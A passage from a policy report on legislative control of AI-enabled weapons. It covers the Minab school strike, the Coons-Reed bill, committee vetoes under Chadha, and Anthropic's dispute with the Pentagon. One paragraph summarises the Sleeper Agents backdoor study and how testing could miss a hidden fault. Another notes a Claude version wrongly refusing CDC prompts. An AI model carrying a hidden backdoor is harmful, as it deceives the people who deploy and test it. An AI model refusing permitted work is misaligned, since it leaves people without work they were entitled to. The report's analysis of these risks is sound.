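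Dereliction of duty fits the reported facts much better. Just Security considered it the most realistic charge even before the warnings became public. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argues that relying on outdated intelligence shows a failure to take all feasible precautions. That conclusion is hard to dispute, because the site was fixed and anyone could examine it in commercial satellite images. Such a failure would make the United States responsible for a breach of the laws of war even if no court convicted anyone.

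### An investigation without published findings

Within a week of the strike, the first two stages of the military's standard damage assessment indicated that the United States had hit the school, according to Cohen's *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*. A general from outside Central Command led a separate investigation and reportedly submitted a report in April. In May, the head of Central Command said the inquiry was "coming to an end" (Bloomberg Government's *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says* (2026)).

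In July, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026) reported that members of Congress were demanding the Pentagon's unpublished findings on the strike. More than 120 days after the strike, the administration had not directly accepted blame, according to the Associated Press (2026). The Pentagon had still not released its findings by 26 November, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026).

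Cohen's sources also said that commanders never ordered the third stage of the damage assessment, in which analysts review all the available intelligence. A US official replied that the independent investigation was meant to replace that stage, and that the delay since April reflected failures going back years. Giving the case to an outsider was sound, but one of Cohen's sources said both reviews could have run at the same time. The outside general's report also went back to the command whose conduct it examined.

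Secrecy also delayed efforts to correct mistakes. Central Command reportedly restricted the interviews to a handful of officers while US forces were still attacking Iran, so other planners could not learn from them. President Trump, who had at first blamed Iran, said in July that a mistake or old intelligence was "possible" but added, "I don't think there can be a conclusive report." Database entries, warnings and approvals could resolve much of that doubt if the military preserved them.

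### Cuts to the offices that track civilian harm

In 2022 the Department of Defense adopted a plan to reduce civilian harm, and Congress wrote a new Civilian Protection Center of Excellence into law. The centre was to collect lessons from past strikes and help commands apply them. In early 2025, US newspapers reported that the department planned to close it and a related policy office.

*A Strike That Changed the Debate*, published by Developments Today, reports that the centre lost about 90% of its budget and staff in the 18 months before the Iran war, and that Central Command's team for assessing civilian casualties shrank from ten people to one. These figures need confirmation from a better source, since the article gives AI a larger role in the strike than Albergotti's sources do. Bloomberg's report that the Pentagon's own review listed staffing cuts among the causes is consistent with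 the article's account of the cuts.

Even a full team might have missed the school, because its members would have faced the same disconnected databases. But assessing civilian casualties takes people as well as records. If a campaign carried out 1,000 strikes in a day, one officer spending just ten minutes on each would need about 167 hours to review them, or roughly a month of eight-hour working days. Ten officers would need about two working days.

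## Informing the legislature and giving it power to intervene

Congressional demands for the Minab findings have little force unless legislators can also pass a law, withhold money or compel witnesses to appear. They have five main powers over AI-enabled weapons:

| Power | What a legislature can do with it | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Legislation | Ban a use of AI, or require tests and approvals | Enough votes, and definitions that officials cannot easily avoid |
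| Money | Refuse to pay for a weapon, or withhold funds until officials hand over a report | A budget detailed enough to show what the money buys |
| Notice | Learn about a weapon, a waiver or an accident in time to react | A deadline, a list of required contents and staff who can assess them |
| Inquiries | Find out what happened and question those responsible | Power to compel witnesses and obtain secret documents |
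| Consent or veto | Stop a weapon or a deployment | A procedure that courts will uphold, and enough time to decide |

Congress often withholds small sums that officials will miss. The annual defence act for fiscal 2026 held back a quarter of the travel budget for Pete Hegseth's office until the Pentagon gave the armed services committees unedited video of its strikes on suspected drug boats. *Senate Bill 4784* (2026), the Senate committee's draft of the next act, lists a section in its contents limiting the Air Force secretary's travel funds until a briefing on a laboratory project. Cutting travel money puts pressure on senior officials without taking equipment from troops.

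A legislature's power to refuse a purchase is less effective for software. A fighter aircraft has its own line in the budget, but a targeting program may be one licence within a large computing contract, and an update that changes its recommendations may cost nothing extra.

### Access to secrets and technical staff

Members of Congress may see classified information without a security clearance, but their staff need one, and the executive controls most of what reaches Congress. A member who gets a one-hour classified briefing without a cleared specialist present is unlikely to notice that testers never flew a drone in snow.

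Britain gives most legislators less access. The House of Commons Defence Committee has no routine right to classified papers. Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee sees secret material, but it mainly oversees the intelligence agencies, and the prime minister can have passages removed from its reports.

Germany's constitution gives the Bundestag's defence committee the powers of a committee of inquiry, and a quarter of its members can force it to investigate, so an opposition with that many seats can start an inquiry. In the US Congress, the majority party normally controls subpoenas. If the President's party holds both chambers, its members can prevent an inquiry into a strike like the one on Minab.

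Congress is also short of technical expertise. It closed its Office of Technology Assessment in 1995, and its audit agency, GAO, set up a dedicated science and technology team only in 2019. Congress has created expert bodies inside the Pentagon. According to LawAI, a legal research institute, the fiscal 2026 defense authorization act set up a steering committee to prepare the department for advanced AI. The deputy secretary of defense and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff will lead it, so legislators cannot treat its advice as independent of the department.

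### The Coons-Reed bill

The U.S. Senate's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026* is the most detailed recent proposal to put human oversight of these weapons into law. Senior Democrats Chris Coons, who works on defence spending, and Jack Reed of the Armed Services Committee introduced it on 8 June 2026. The bill would make it US policy to "maximize uses" of autonomy and AI while keeping "continuous and rigorous human oversight".

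Much of the text turns the department's existing review into law, but with some important changes:

| | Directive 3000.09 (2023) | Coons-Reed bill |
|---|---|---|
| Does it cover AI decision support? | Usually not | Apparently, as an "artificial intelligence capability" |
| Who approves a weapon before fielding? | Two under secretaries and the Vice Chairman | One under secretary, after consulting the Vice Chairman |
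| How long does approval last? | Until a substantial change | Three years |
| What can officials waive? | The senior review, but not the legal review | The updated legal review |
| Who can change the rule? | The executive | Congress |

The bill's main advantage is that it would apparently cover programs like Maven. But approval would depend on a single official, the under secretary for research and engineering, who also oversees the department's chief AI office and its drive to adopt AI. The under secretary for policy would lose the power to refuse approval.

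The department would assign each autonomous weapon one of two risk levels, based on what could happen if it failed. Level 1 means little or no risk to human life or safety, and Level 2 means moderate to high risk. The armoured-vehicle drone would clearly be Level 2.

For other AI, Level 2 covers software that uses protected personal or medical data, or whose failure would severely affect its mission. The definition does not mention deaths. A targeting program would probably still qualify, but because its failure would affect the mission, not because it might wrongly recommend people as targets.

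Coons and Reed (2026) say in their summary of the *Responsible Artificial Intelligence in Defense Act of 2026* that its two levels scale human oversight to the risk. The bill barely does this, because both levels require the same review and Level 2 adds only a privacy assessment for AI capabilities. The bill also presents the levels as a definition of "appropriate levels of human judgment", but neither specifies what a person must know or do.

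The bill's three-year limit on approvals would force officials to review a weapon again, when its original approvers may have left. Weapons that the department has already approved or exempted under the directive would also need a new review, unless the bill exempts them. But an approval also covers any "substantially similar variant". If engineers retrained a drone's software every two weeks, they would produce about 78 versions in three years. Each might count as similar to the one before, yet the last could behave very differently from the first. The bill's separate rules on testing after changes would then matter more than the expiry date.

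The under secretary could waive an updated legal review during a conflict or for a "compelling national interest". The text allows a temporary waiver "for longer than one year". This may be a mistake for "no longer than", but as written it sets no upper limit.

The bill lists ten exemptions, including mines, unarmed vehicles, manually guided munitions and supervised defences against sudden or massed attacks. One covers "autonomous or semi-autonomous systems that are not weapon systems". The department could argue that this includes a headquarters program for ranking targets, and exempting such a program would undo the bill's main improvement. Congress could prevent that by stating that the exemption never covers software used to select or recommend targets.

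Under the bill, the Secretary of Defense would have to report to the defence committees by 31 January each year until 2037. The report would have to cover "the administration of this section" but would not have to give the number of approvals, refusals, waivers or accidents.

A rival proposal by Senator Adam Schiff, the U.S. Senate's *HALO Act Text* (2026), puts more emphasis on people. Under the heading "accountable individuals", it would give the Secretary 90 days to issue rules for a clear chain of command for each AI-enabled weapon it covers. Coons and Reed's proposal makes personnel responsible in general terms, but an investigator needs to identify the specific person responsible.

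### The 30-day rule for weapons that nobody monitors

The tenth exemption in the Coons-Reed bill deals with weapons that no person continuously monitors, such as the armoured-vehicle drone after it loses its link. The department could use one if it met three conditions:

1. The Secretary, after the normal review, finds the weapon safer and more reliable for the intended use than approved alternatives with continuous human supervision.
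2. The Secretary notifies the congressional defence committees of the intended use.
3. No defence committee objects within 30 days.

Any one of these four committees, the armed services and appropriations committees of each chamber, could stop the weapon. This would give legislators real power before anyone launched it, which few democracies do.

The comparison with supervised weapons is sensible but hard to carry out. Suppose a supervised drone attacks the wrong target in 2% of trials and an unsupervised one in 1%. In 300 trials of each, testers would expect six errors from the first and three from the second, a gap that could easily arise by chance. They would need about 2,300 trials of each drone for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. The bill is also unclear about what happens if the department has never approved a supervised weapon for the same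 task. The Secretary might then be unable to make the finding, or might claim there is nothing to compare.

The notice itself need only state the intended use. To judge it, a committee would also need to know:

- where the weapon will operate, against what targets and for how long;
- which supervised weapon the Secretary used for comparison;
- the number of trials and errors for each weapon, separated by terrain and weather;
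- whether the department will field the same software version that it tested;
- what the weapon does when something unexpected happens;
- who will report mistakes, and how many would end its use.

Thirty days is enough to read such a file but probably not to commission new tests. The period also includes holidays, so if the Secretary sent a notice at the start of August, when Congress usually leaves Washington, it could end before members returned. Silence counts as permission, so a busy or poorly staffed committee would approve a weapon by doing nothing.

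The exemption, read literally, also removes too many requirements. Under the bill, an exempt weapon would not need human monitoring, a means of deactivation or renewal every three years, and the test office's detailed duties would not cover it. An unmonitored weapon could therefore stay in service indefinitely, even though a monitored one would need a new approval after three years. The separate ban on lethal force without appropriate human judgment would still apply. Congress could fix the problem by exempting these weapons only from continuous monitoring.

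### Why the committee veto would probably fail in court

In *INS v. Chadha* (1983), the US Supreme Court considered a law that let either chamber of Congress overrule the attorney general's decision to suspend a deportation. The government had suspended the deportation of Jagdish Chadha, a former foreign student. In 1975 the House of Representatives cancelled the suspension by a resolution, without the approval of the Senate or the President.

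The court struck down this "legislative veto" by seven votes to two. It reasoned that the House had changed the legal rights and duties of people outside Congress, which is what a law does. The constitution requires both chambers to pass a law and then present it to the President, who may sign or veto it. Congress cannot exempt itself from this procedure when it gives an official a power.

A veto by one committee is even further from that procedure than a veto by one chamber. If a 27-member committee voted 14 to 13 against the armoured-vehicle drone, 14 legislators would stop the Secretary from using a power that the rest of the statute granted. Defenders could argue that the committee's silence is only a condition of the exemption, and that Congress may attach conditions to the powers it delegates. Justice Byron White made a similar argument in his *Chadha* dissent, but the majority rejected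 it. A court that ruled on the committee veto would therefore almost certainly strike it down.

If a court struck down the veto, it would be harder to predict what would happen to the rest of the exemption. In *Chadha*, the court removed the veto and left the attorney general's power in place. If judges did the same here, the Secretary could use unmonitored weapons after giving notice and waiting 30 days, even if all four committees objected. If they decided that Congress would not have created the exemption without the veto, the whole exemption would fall. The bill does not specify which result Congress intends, but Congress could settle this by adding one sentence.

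Such a case might never reach a court. Since 1983, Congress has continued to write requirements for committee approval into laws, and presidents have often declared them invalid when signing. Departments frequently comply anyway, because the same committees decide their budgets. They may stop complying when a president cares enough about the outcome. In 2019 the Pentagon moved $1 billion towards a border wall despite objections from House committees whose approval it had traditionally sought.

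There are several lawful alternatives:

| Procedure | Who must act to stop the weapon | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Notice and a waiting period | Both chambers, by passing a law | The President can veto that law |
| A joint resolution of disapproval with a guaranteed vote | Both chambers, usually with two-thirds majorities | Few resolutions can overcome a veto |
| A ban unless Congress approves the weapon by law | Nobody, since the weapon stays illegal without approval | Useful weapons may wait a long time |
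| Funding that expires each year | Either chamber, by refusing to renew it | Congress may renew it without looking closely |

With full attendance, overriding a veto takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, compared with 14 in the committee example. In 2019 both chambers voted to block arms sales to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. President Trump vetoed the resolutions, and the Senate failed to override the vetoes.

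For the riskiest weapons, the strongest option is a ban that only Congress can lift, because the executive then has to persuade legislators rather than wait to see whether they organise against it. Congress could limit the delay by approving a category of use, such as attacks on warships far from civilian shipping, instead of voting on each model of drone. Notice to Congress and a waiting period would be enough for weapons that pose less danger to civilians.

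### What the Senate committee adopted

The Senate Armed Services Committee included much of the Coons-Reed bill in its draft of the fiscal 2027 defence act, which it completed on 10 June. Congress has passed a defence act every year for more than six decades, so a provision in it is far more likely to become law than a separate bill.

The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that the Republican majority accepted the text and also used substantial parts of Mark Kelly's bill on ultimate human responsibility. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026) links the measure to Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon.

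Under the committee's draft, covered systems would have to:

- allow operators to supervise them and to intervene or end an attack;
- have fail-safe mechanisms for manual control;
- give their controllers enough data to monitor them;
- keep records of the data and logic behind their choice of targets.

The requirement for records would help investigators most. After a strike like the one on Minab, they could check whether software had recommended the building and which information it had used. "Logic" is harder to record because a neural network does not produce a list of reasons. Units would therefore also need to save a copy of the software that investigators could rerun.

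The draft would also create a repository of system failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. Near misses are especially valuable because they reveal a fault before anyone dies. If ten units each saw a drone briefly mistake a bus for a tank, each might dismiss it as a fluke, but an analyst who read all ten reports would not. In *Senate NDAA Draft Strengthens Human Oversight of Autonomous Weapons*, Rocco welcomed the repository and the draft's privacy assessments on behalf of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation. The repository will help legislators only if their committees can read the results and units report honestly, which they won't do if they expect punishment for every report.

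The same draft would give the independent test office a large role in checking AI. But the office has already lost most of its staff, and the Arms Control Association notes that the Pentagon's latest budget request would cut its funding by two-thirds. Congress decides the final amount and could restore the money.

### The ban on AI decisions to launch nuclear weapons

The committee's draft prohibits the use of autonomy or AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". Coons and Reed had proposed nearly the same ban, without the word "detonation". A group of Democrats and one Republican had sought such a rule in 2023, and the idea has little open opposition. The fiscal 2025 defence act declared that AI should not undermine the need for positive human action in carrying out a president's nuclear orders, but this was a statement of policy, which is weaker than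 a prohibition.

The ban would keep launch authority with a person, but it would not guarantee that the person had good information. Software could still interpret satellite and radar data, report that missiles were approaching and recommend a response. A president with only a few minutes to decide would be much like the officer who approves a target from a summary.

A bill that Senator Kirsten Gillibrand proposed on 2 June went further and would have banned AI from the targeting of nuclear weapons. The committee left out that ban. A complete ban on AI in nuclear systems could also remove software that spots false alarms, so it may be better to regulate AI in warning systems separately. For example, Congress could require that a warning never rest on AI analysis alone and that officers see the original sensor data.

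### The House version and the two texts of December

The House Armed Services Committee started with a draft more favourable to rapid adoption. It contained a framework for the "rapid deployment" of AI models and a section to update policy on autonomous and AI-enabled systems. In its one-page summary, *FY27 NDAA*, the committee promises to accelerate autonomous systems and reduce "needless regulations". Before the committee considered the bill, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) urged both chambers, in its *NDAA Letter to SASC and HASC AI and Autonomous Weapons* (2026), to ensure that service members held final authority over lethal autonomous weapons. The letter cited Vice President J.D. Vance's calls to keep life-and-death decisions in human hands.

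The full House passed its version on 22 July. Normally, senior members of both committees then negotiate a single text, which each chamber passes before it goes to the President. That had not happened by 9 December. On 8 December the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) published what it called "negotiated language", and the House published a different bill the same day. *Competing defense bills emerge* (Cole, 2026) reports that the two chambers had failed to agree on a compromise.

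Congress had therefore neither included any AI rule in an agreed bill nor finally rejected one. The procurement and research parts of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) include standards for autonomous defences against small drones, autonomy requirements for uncrewed vessels and a section on the test office's deputy directors. Those sections do not determine whether the Senate committee's rules on human responsibility will become law, because Congress could put such rules in another part of the act. The committee's announcement on 8 December did not describe its AI provisions.

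Anyone checking the final act should look for the duty to keep targeting records, the incident repository, the nuclear ban and any exemption for unmonitored weapons. The details of each provision matter as much as its inclusion. If Congress could not read the repository, for example, legislators would depend on whatever the department chose to tell them.

Other proposals may also return, including a bill that a bipartisan group of senators introduced in October to create reporting requirements and voluntary guidance for large AI contractors (Vincent, 2026, *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*). Reports from contractors would give Congress a second source of information if the department's account were incomplete.

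### The House of Lords inquiry

Britain's most thorough parliamentary study of these weapons came from the unelected House of Lords. In December 2023 a special Lords committee published *Proceed with Caution*, which found that the government's practice had not matched its promise of an "ambitious, safe and responsible" approach to military AI.

The committee called for human control throughout an autonomous weapon's life, a procurement system suited to AI, and a British effort to prohibit AI in nuclear command, control and communications. It also wanted Parliament to be central to decisions about autonomous weapons, and argued that Parliament therefore needed enough information to examine problems before they occurred.

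The government replied in February 2024. It agreed with much of the general approach but declined to adopt an official definition of an autonomous weapon, although the committee had considered one both possible and necessary. It repeated its commitment to human political control of nuclear weapons. A minister could keep that commitment while relying on AI for warnings and communications, which the committee's proposed prohibition would have covered.

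The British government's refusal to define autonomous weapons makes Parliament's other powers harder to use. If Parliament asks how many of these weapons the forces own, ministers can reply that the answer depends on the definition. The government had some reason for caution, since a poor definition could cover old defensive systems or limit Britain's position in the Geneva talks. But the US Department of Defense has used a definition since 2012 and has kept buying weapons.

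An inquiry can expose such gaps and make ministers explain themselves in public, but it cannot compel them to accept its conclusions. Although the government must by convention reply to a committee's report, the Lords committee had no power to delay a weapon or withhold its funding.

### The Bundestag and armed drones

The Bundestag had more power over Germany's armed drones because it controlled the money. Its budget committee had to approve any defence contract worth more than €25 million, and it used that power to decide separately on buying a drone and buying its weapons.

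In June 2018 the committee approved a lease of about €900 million for Israeli Heron TP drones. The drones could carry missiles, but the lease included none. The governing parties, Angela Merkel's Christian Democrats and the Social Democrats, had agreed to decide on arming them only after a debate about law and ethics. The defence ministry organised public discussions in 2020, and supporters argued that armed drones would protect German soldiers on patrol. In December 2020 the Social Democrats' leaders withheld their support for arming the drones, saying the debate had been too short.

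A new government that included the Social Democrats accepted armed drones in its 2021 coalition agreement but rejected illegal killings and fully autonomous lethal weapons. In April 2022, several weeks after Russia invaded Ukraine, the budget committee approved about €150 million for 140 missiles.

This process took almost four years from the lease to the missiles. Critics could fairly object that soldiers abroad went without protection while politicians argued. However, the delay came mainly from disagreement within the governing coalition, and elected politicians took public responsibility for both the refusal and the later approval. The case also involved a remotely piloted drone, which changes little after purchase. With an AI-enabled drone, a budget committee might approve the purchase with supervised software and never vote on a free update that lets the drone select its own targets.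 A similar rule for AI-enabled weapons would have to require a new decision whenever an update added such an ability.

### Speed and secrecy

The strongest argument against legislative control is that it cannot keep pace with software or war. Between the Senate committee's decision on the defence act on 10 June and the publication of the rival texts in December, a company that retrained its model every two weeks could have produced about 13 versions. At that pace, detailed technical rules would be out of date before they became law.

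Legislators can avoid much of this problem by regulating things that change slowly. A duty to keep records, report accidents within a set time or get approval before using a weapon against people does not depend on which model the weapon uses. The legislature would not need to vote on individual targets. Thirty days' notice before first use would add about 4% to a two-year development programme, and the department could send the test data earlier so that the notice period overlapped with training. Coons and Reed argue that strict oversight "is not a brake on adoption" because it makes confident adoption possible. They have not yet shown this, but the unanswered questions about Minab suggest that weak oversight can damage trust.

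Emergencies need a separate rule. A legislature could allow emergency use of a new weapon, much as Germany allows emergency deployments, if the government reported the use within 48 hours and ended it after 30 days unless the legislature approved. The legislature would have to pass this rule into law in advance, so that continued use did not depend on another committee veto.

The need for secrecy is a stronger objection to sharing some information with legislatures than other information. If an enemy learned that a drone failed to recognise tanks under a particular type of netting, soldiers could die. Legislatures and executives both sometimes leak secrets. In 1976 a secret House report on US intelligence reached the press after the House had voted not to release it. In March 2025 senior officials, including Hegseth, discussed an imminent attack in Yemen in a group chat that accidentally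 included a journalist.

Governments can limit the danger of disclosure by giving different groups different information. The public can see the number of reviews, refusals, waivers and serious accidents. Defence committees can see the intended uses and overall error rates. A smaller group of legislators and specialists with security clearance can examine the conditions in which a weapon fails. Withholding all three kinds of information because the last is sensitive would help protect soldiers, but it would also let officials avoid questions.

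Relations between the legislature and the defense department also affect how much information they share. *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* (Field, 2026) describes a year of public disagreements and frustration between Congress and the Pentagon. A department that expects hostile questions may withhold more information, which gives legislators another reason to write reporting duties into law.

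### What polls show about public opinion

Supporters of new rules often appeal to public concern. Zaza Tsotniashvili, a professor in Georgia quoted by Small Wars Journal (2026), said that Congress was responding to public and allied worries about civilian deaths "without any clear human decision-maker in the chain". Polls support the general claim that the public is concerned, but the answers depend heavily on the question asked.

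In late 2020, the polling company Ipsos surveyed adults in 28 countries for the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots. It told them that lethal autonomous weapons could select and attack targets without human intervention, unlike existing drones, and that the United Nations was reviewing the weapons' strategic, legal and moral implications. It then asked how they felt about "the use of such lethal autonomous weapons systems in war". Overall, 61% were opposed, 21% were in favour and the rest were unsure. In the United States, 55% were opposed. The sponsor wanted a ban, and mentioning the UN review may have made the weapons seem more troubling, but the description was reasonably accurate.

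In 2018 the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, asked American internet users whether the United States should develop AI for warfare. Thirty per cent said yes and 39% said no. When asked to suppose that adversaries were already developing such technology, 45% said yes and 25% said no. The shift shows how much mentioning rivals can affect answers. The results are not directly comparable with polling on autonomous weapons, because "AI for warfare" is a much broader category that could include software for repairing trucks.

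In experiments published in 2016, the political scientist Michael Horowitz found a similar effect. Americans became more willing to support autonomous weapons when they read that the weapons would protect US troops or work better than the alternatives. Many people therefore seem to object to these weapons in general but accept them for particular purposes.

All of this research predates the widespread use of AI chatbots, the reported drone killings in Ukraine and the strike on Minab, so it is a poor guide to opinion in 2026. It also measured opinion of the weapons themselves, which doesn't show who voters think should control them. A voter might support the weapons but want Congress to approve each new use, or oppose them but trust generals more than legislators to control them. Pollsters would learn more by describing one weapon, such as a drone that attacks vehicles without a radio link,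 and asking who should have to approve it.

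## Deciding what AI suppliers may restrict

Companies that supply AI to armed forces can also restrict it by forbidding some uses or building models that refuse them. In early 2026 the US Department of Defense demanded that its suppliers drop such limits, and Anthropic refused to drop two of them. The dispute led to two lawsuits with opposite results. Neither resolved who should decide whether a new use of AI is allowed when a democracy's laws don't cover it.

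### How a supplier can limit military use

A usage policy is a company's list of things customers may not do with its product. Customers accept it in a contract, which may add other terms. A company can also train its model to refuse certain requests, or send employees with security clearances to work alongside military users.

| Limit | What the supplier can do | What the armed forces can see | What they can override |
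|---|---|---|---|
| Usage policy | Forbid uses, and often revise the list | The full text | Nothing on paper, but the supplier may never notice a breach |
| Contract terms | Sue or end the contract after a breach | The full text | Nothing alone, but they can renegotiate or change supplier |
| Model training | Make the model refuse some requests | The refusals, but not always the reasons | Nothing on the spot, but they can reject the model |
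| Cleared staff | Object, withdraw help or report misuse | Who the staff are and what they work on | The staff's access, which the government can end |

Some of these limits may do little in practice, as the department's use of Claude shows. From March 2025 it used a version called Claude Gov, which it obtained through other companies' platforms. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the military usage policy allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing these prohibitions and could not see what military users typed. Claude Gov recorded a risk score for each prompt, but the company could not read the scores and the feature could not block anything.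 If an officer had broken the policy, Anthropic would probably have found out only from the press or an insider.

Training a model to refuse certain requests can stop a user immediately, but it can also block legitimate work. In 2025 a commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, until Anthropic helped fix the problem. Armed forces can look for such refusals before they rely on a model. The department and its cloud providers test each new version of Claude with prompts that imitate real tasks. Once they install it, Anthropic cannot alter it or shut it down, and the department can decline the next version.

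Cleared staff may notice misuse that their employer cannot see, but they are not allowed to discuss a secret operation with managers who lack the right clearance. US law protects many contractor employees who report violations to Congress or an inspector general. Such reports are more useful to a democracy than private complaints to the company because they reach people with public authority.

### From "any lawful use" to a ban

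In autumn 2025 the department wanted to offer Claude on GenAI.mil, its internal AI platform, and told Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses". Hegseth made this demand general policy in his AI memo of 9 January 2026, ordering officials to put "any lawful use" wording into every contract for AI services.

Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept two, on fully autonomous weapons and on mass surveillance of Americans. Amodei (2026), in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, accepted that fully autonomous weapons might one day be critical to national defence, but argued that current models were not reliable enough to power them. He had offered to work with the department on making the models more reliable. He objected to mass surveillance on democratic grounds. The government can buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant,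 and AI can combine them into a detailed picture of anyone's life. He thought this was legal only because the law had not caught up with AI.

Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, led the negotiations for the department. He later told the court that at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders suggested that officials could call the company in real time to ask for an exception to one of its limits. If that account is right, the department had good reason to object, because an officer under attack cannot wait for a company to decide on an exception. Judge Rita Lin, who heard the California case, found no evidence that Anthropic sought any control over operations beyond its usage policy.

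On 24 February Hegseth gave Amodei until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept "all lawful uses". If Amodei refused, Hegseth would designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk, or might invoke the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the President direct private industry for national defence. Amodei pointed out that the first threat implied Claude was a danger and the second implied it was essential. He refused on 26 February and offered to help the department move to another supplier.

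On the afternoon of 27 February, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave departments like Defense six months to phase it out. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the supply-chain designation and forbade military contractors to do any business with Anthropic. He accused the company of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* that, as far as it knew, its two exceptions had not affected any government mission.

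Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March. On 4 March, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here." On 5 March, the department ordered its offices to remove Claude within 180 days.

### Two courts, two statutes

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because Hegseth had relied on two different laws.

| | District court, California | D.C. Circuit appeals court, Washington |
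|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252 of the US military code | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| First ruling | 26 March: suspended the ban and designation | 8 April: left the designation in force |
| Main ruling | 27 August: for Anthropic on most claims | 25 September: for the department, 2–1 |

Section 3252 concerns the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage or subvert a national security system. Lin held that openly insisting on contract terms is not sabotage, and that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its public criticism. The department had also dropped its claim that Anthropic could switch Claude off during an operation, and it conceded that Hegseth had no legal power to order contractors to boycott the company.

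Lin found failures of oversight inside the government too. The law required Hegseth to tell congressional committees which milder measures he had considered, but the six identical letters he sent didn't discuss any. The department's rules assign the risk assessment to the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael wrote it while he was negotiating with the company. Michael holds the post that would approve AI-enabled weapons under the Coons-Reed bill, and his double role shows the risk of giving one official so much power.

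The D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) concerned only the 2018 law. Judge Gregory Katsas found that the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it performing authorised tasks (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. At the May hearing, she had called the designation "a spectacular overreach by the government" (Bloomberg Government, *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*).

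The September ruling lets the department keep removing Claude and bar its use in defence work. Lin's ruling still matters for the wider ban and the boycott, though Axios reported that the government was expected to appeal (*Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*, 2026). On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the decision gave the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The case was still open in mid-November (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). Morse expects the full court to rehear it because the court has reversed rulings favouring the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

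The two courts differed most over whether a supplier might secretly tamper with a future model. Such tampering is technically possible. In a 2024 experiment called *Sleeper Agents*, researchers from Anthropic and elsewhere trained a model to write safe code when told the year was 2023 and code with hidden weaknesses when told it was 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. Ordinary testing could easily miss something similar. If a hidden fault appeared in one prompt out of 10,000 and testers tried 3,000 realistic prompts, the chance of missing it would be:

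(1 − 0.0001)³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 74%

But this danger exists with any supplier, and the department conceded in California that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. An "any lawful use" contract would not prevent sabotage, because a company that intended it could still sign one. Harder tests, a second supplier and the ability to keep using an older version of the model would protect the military better.

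### OpenAI's agreement

OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department within hours of the ban. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the agreement included "human responsibility for the use of force, including for autonomous weapon systems". The contract wording OpenAI published allows the department to use the system for all lawful purposes, but not to "independently direct autonomous weapons" where law, regulation or department policy requires human control.

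That condition may exclude very little. Directive 3000.09 requires human judgment but not necessarily control after launch, so the department could argue that the clause does not apply to a weapon that nobody can stop once launched. Anthropic's exception would have applied even where law and policy permitted the weapon.

OpenAI said the agreement tied the department to the rules as they stood, even if officials later loosened them. This became important in June, when Trump ordered a revision of the directive. The agreement's published text cites the January 2023 version in a sentence about testing, but the clause on human control has no date, so lawyers could disagree about which version applies.

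The company also relied on practical limits. It would provide its models only through the cloud, keep control of its safety software and involve engineers with security clearances. Cloud-only access would prevent a drone from using the model after losing its radio link, but it would not limit a headquarters program that recommends targets over a secure network. In a leaked memo to staff, Amodei reportedly dismissed OpenAI's safety layer as "safety theater", though he was criticising a direct competitor.

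In early March OpenAI announced added wording against deliberate surveillance of Americans, including through personal data the government buys. The department accepted a limit on surveillance close to the one Amodei had wanted, which suggests that they could have settled at least part of their dispute.

### The case for leaving the decision to elected governments

Voters can remove a president but not a company's chief executive. If elected leaders decide that a use of force is lawful and necessary, a supplier that blocks it puts its own judgment above theirs. Amodei accepts the general principle that the department, "not private companies", makes military decisions.

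Private limits would also make military rules depend on which company won a contract. One company might refuse to support autonomous weapons, another to help with nuclear planning, and a third to work on a particular war. Soldiers using several products could face different prohibitions in each, and a newly elected government would inherit limits its predecessor had agreed to.

Companies also know less than governments about the military situation. In 2022 Elon Musk refused a Ukrainian request to activate SpaceX's Starlink satellite internet near Crimea for an attack on Russia's fleet. He later said that agreeing would have made SpaceX complicit in a major act of war. Whether or not his decision was right, it was made by a businessman rather than by Ukraine's elected government.

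### The case for letting a supplier refuse

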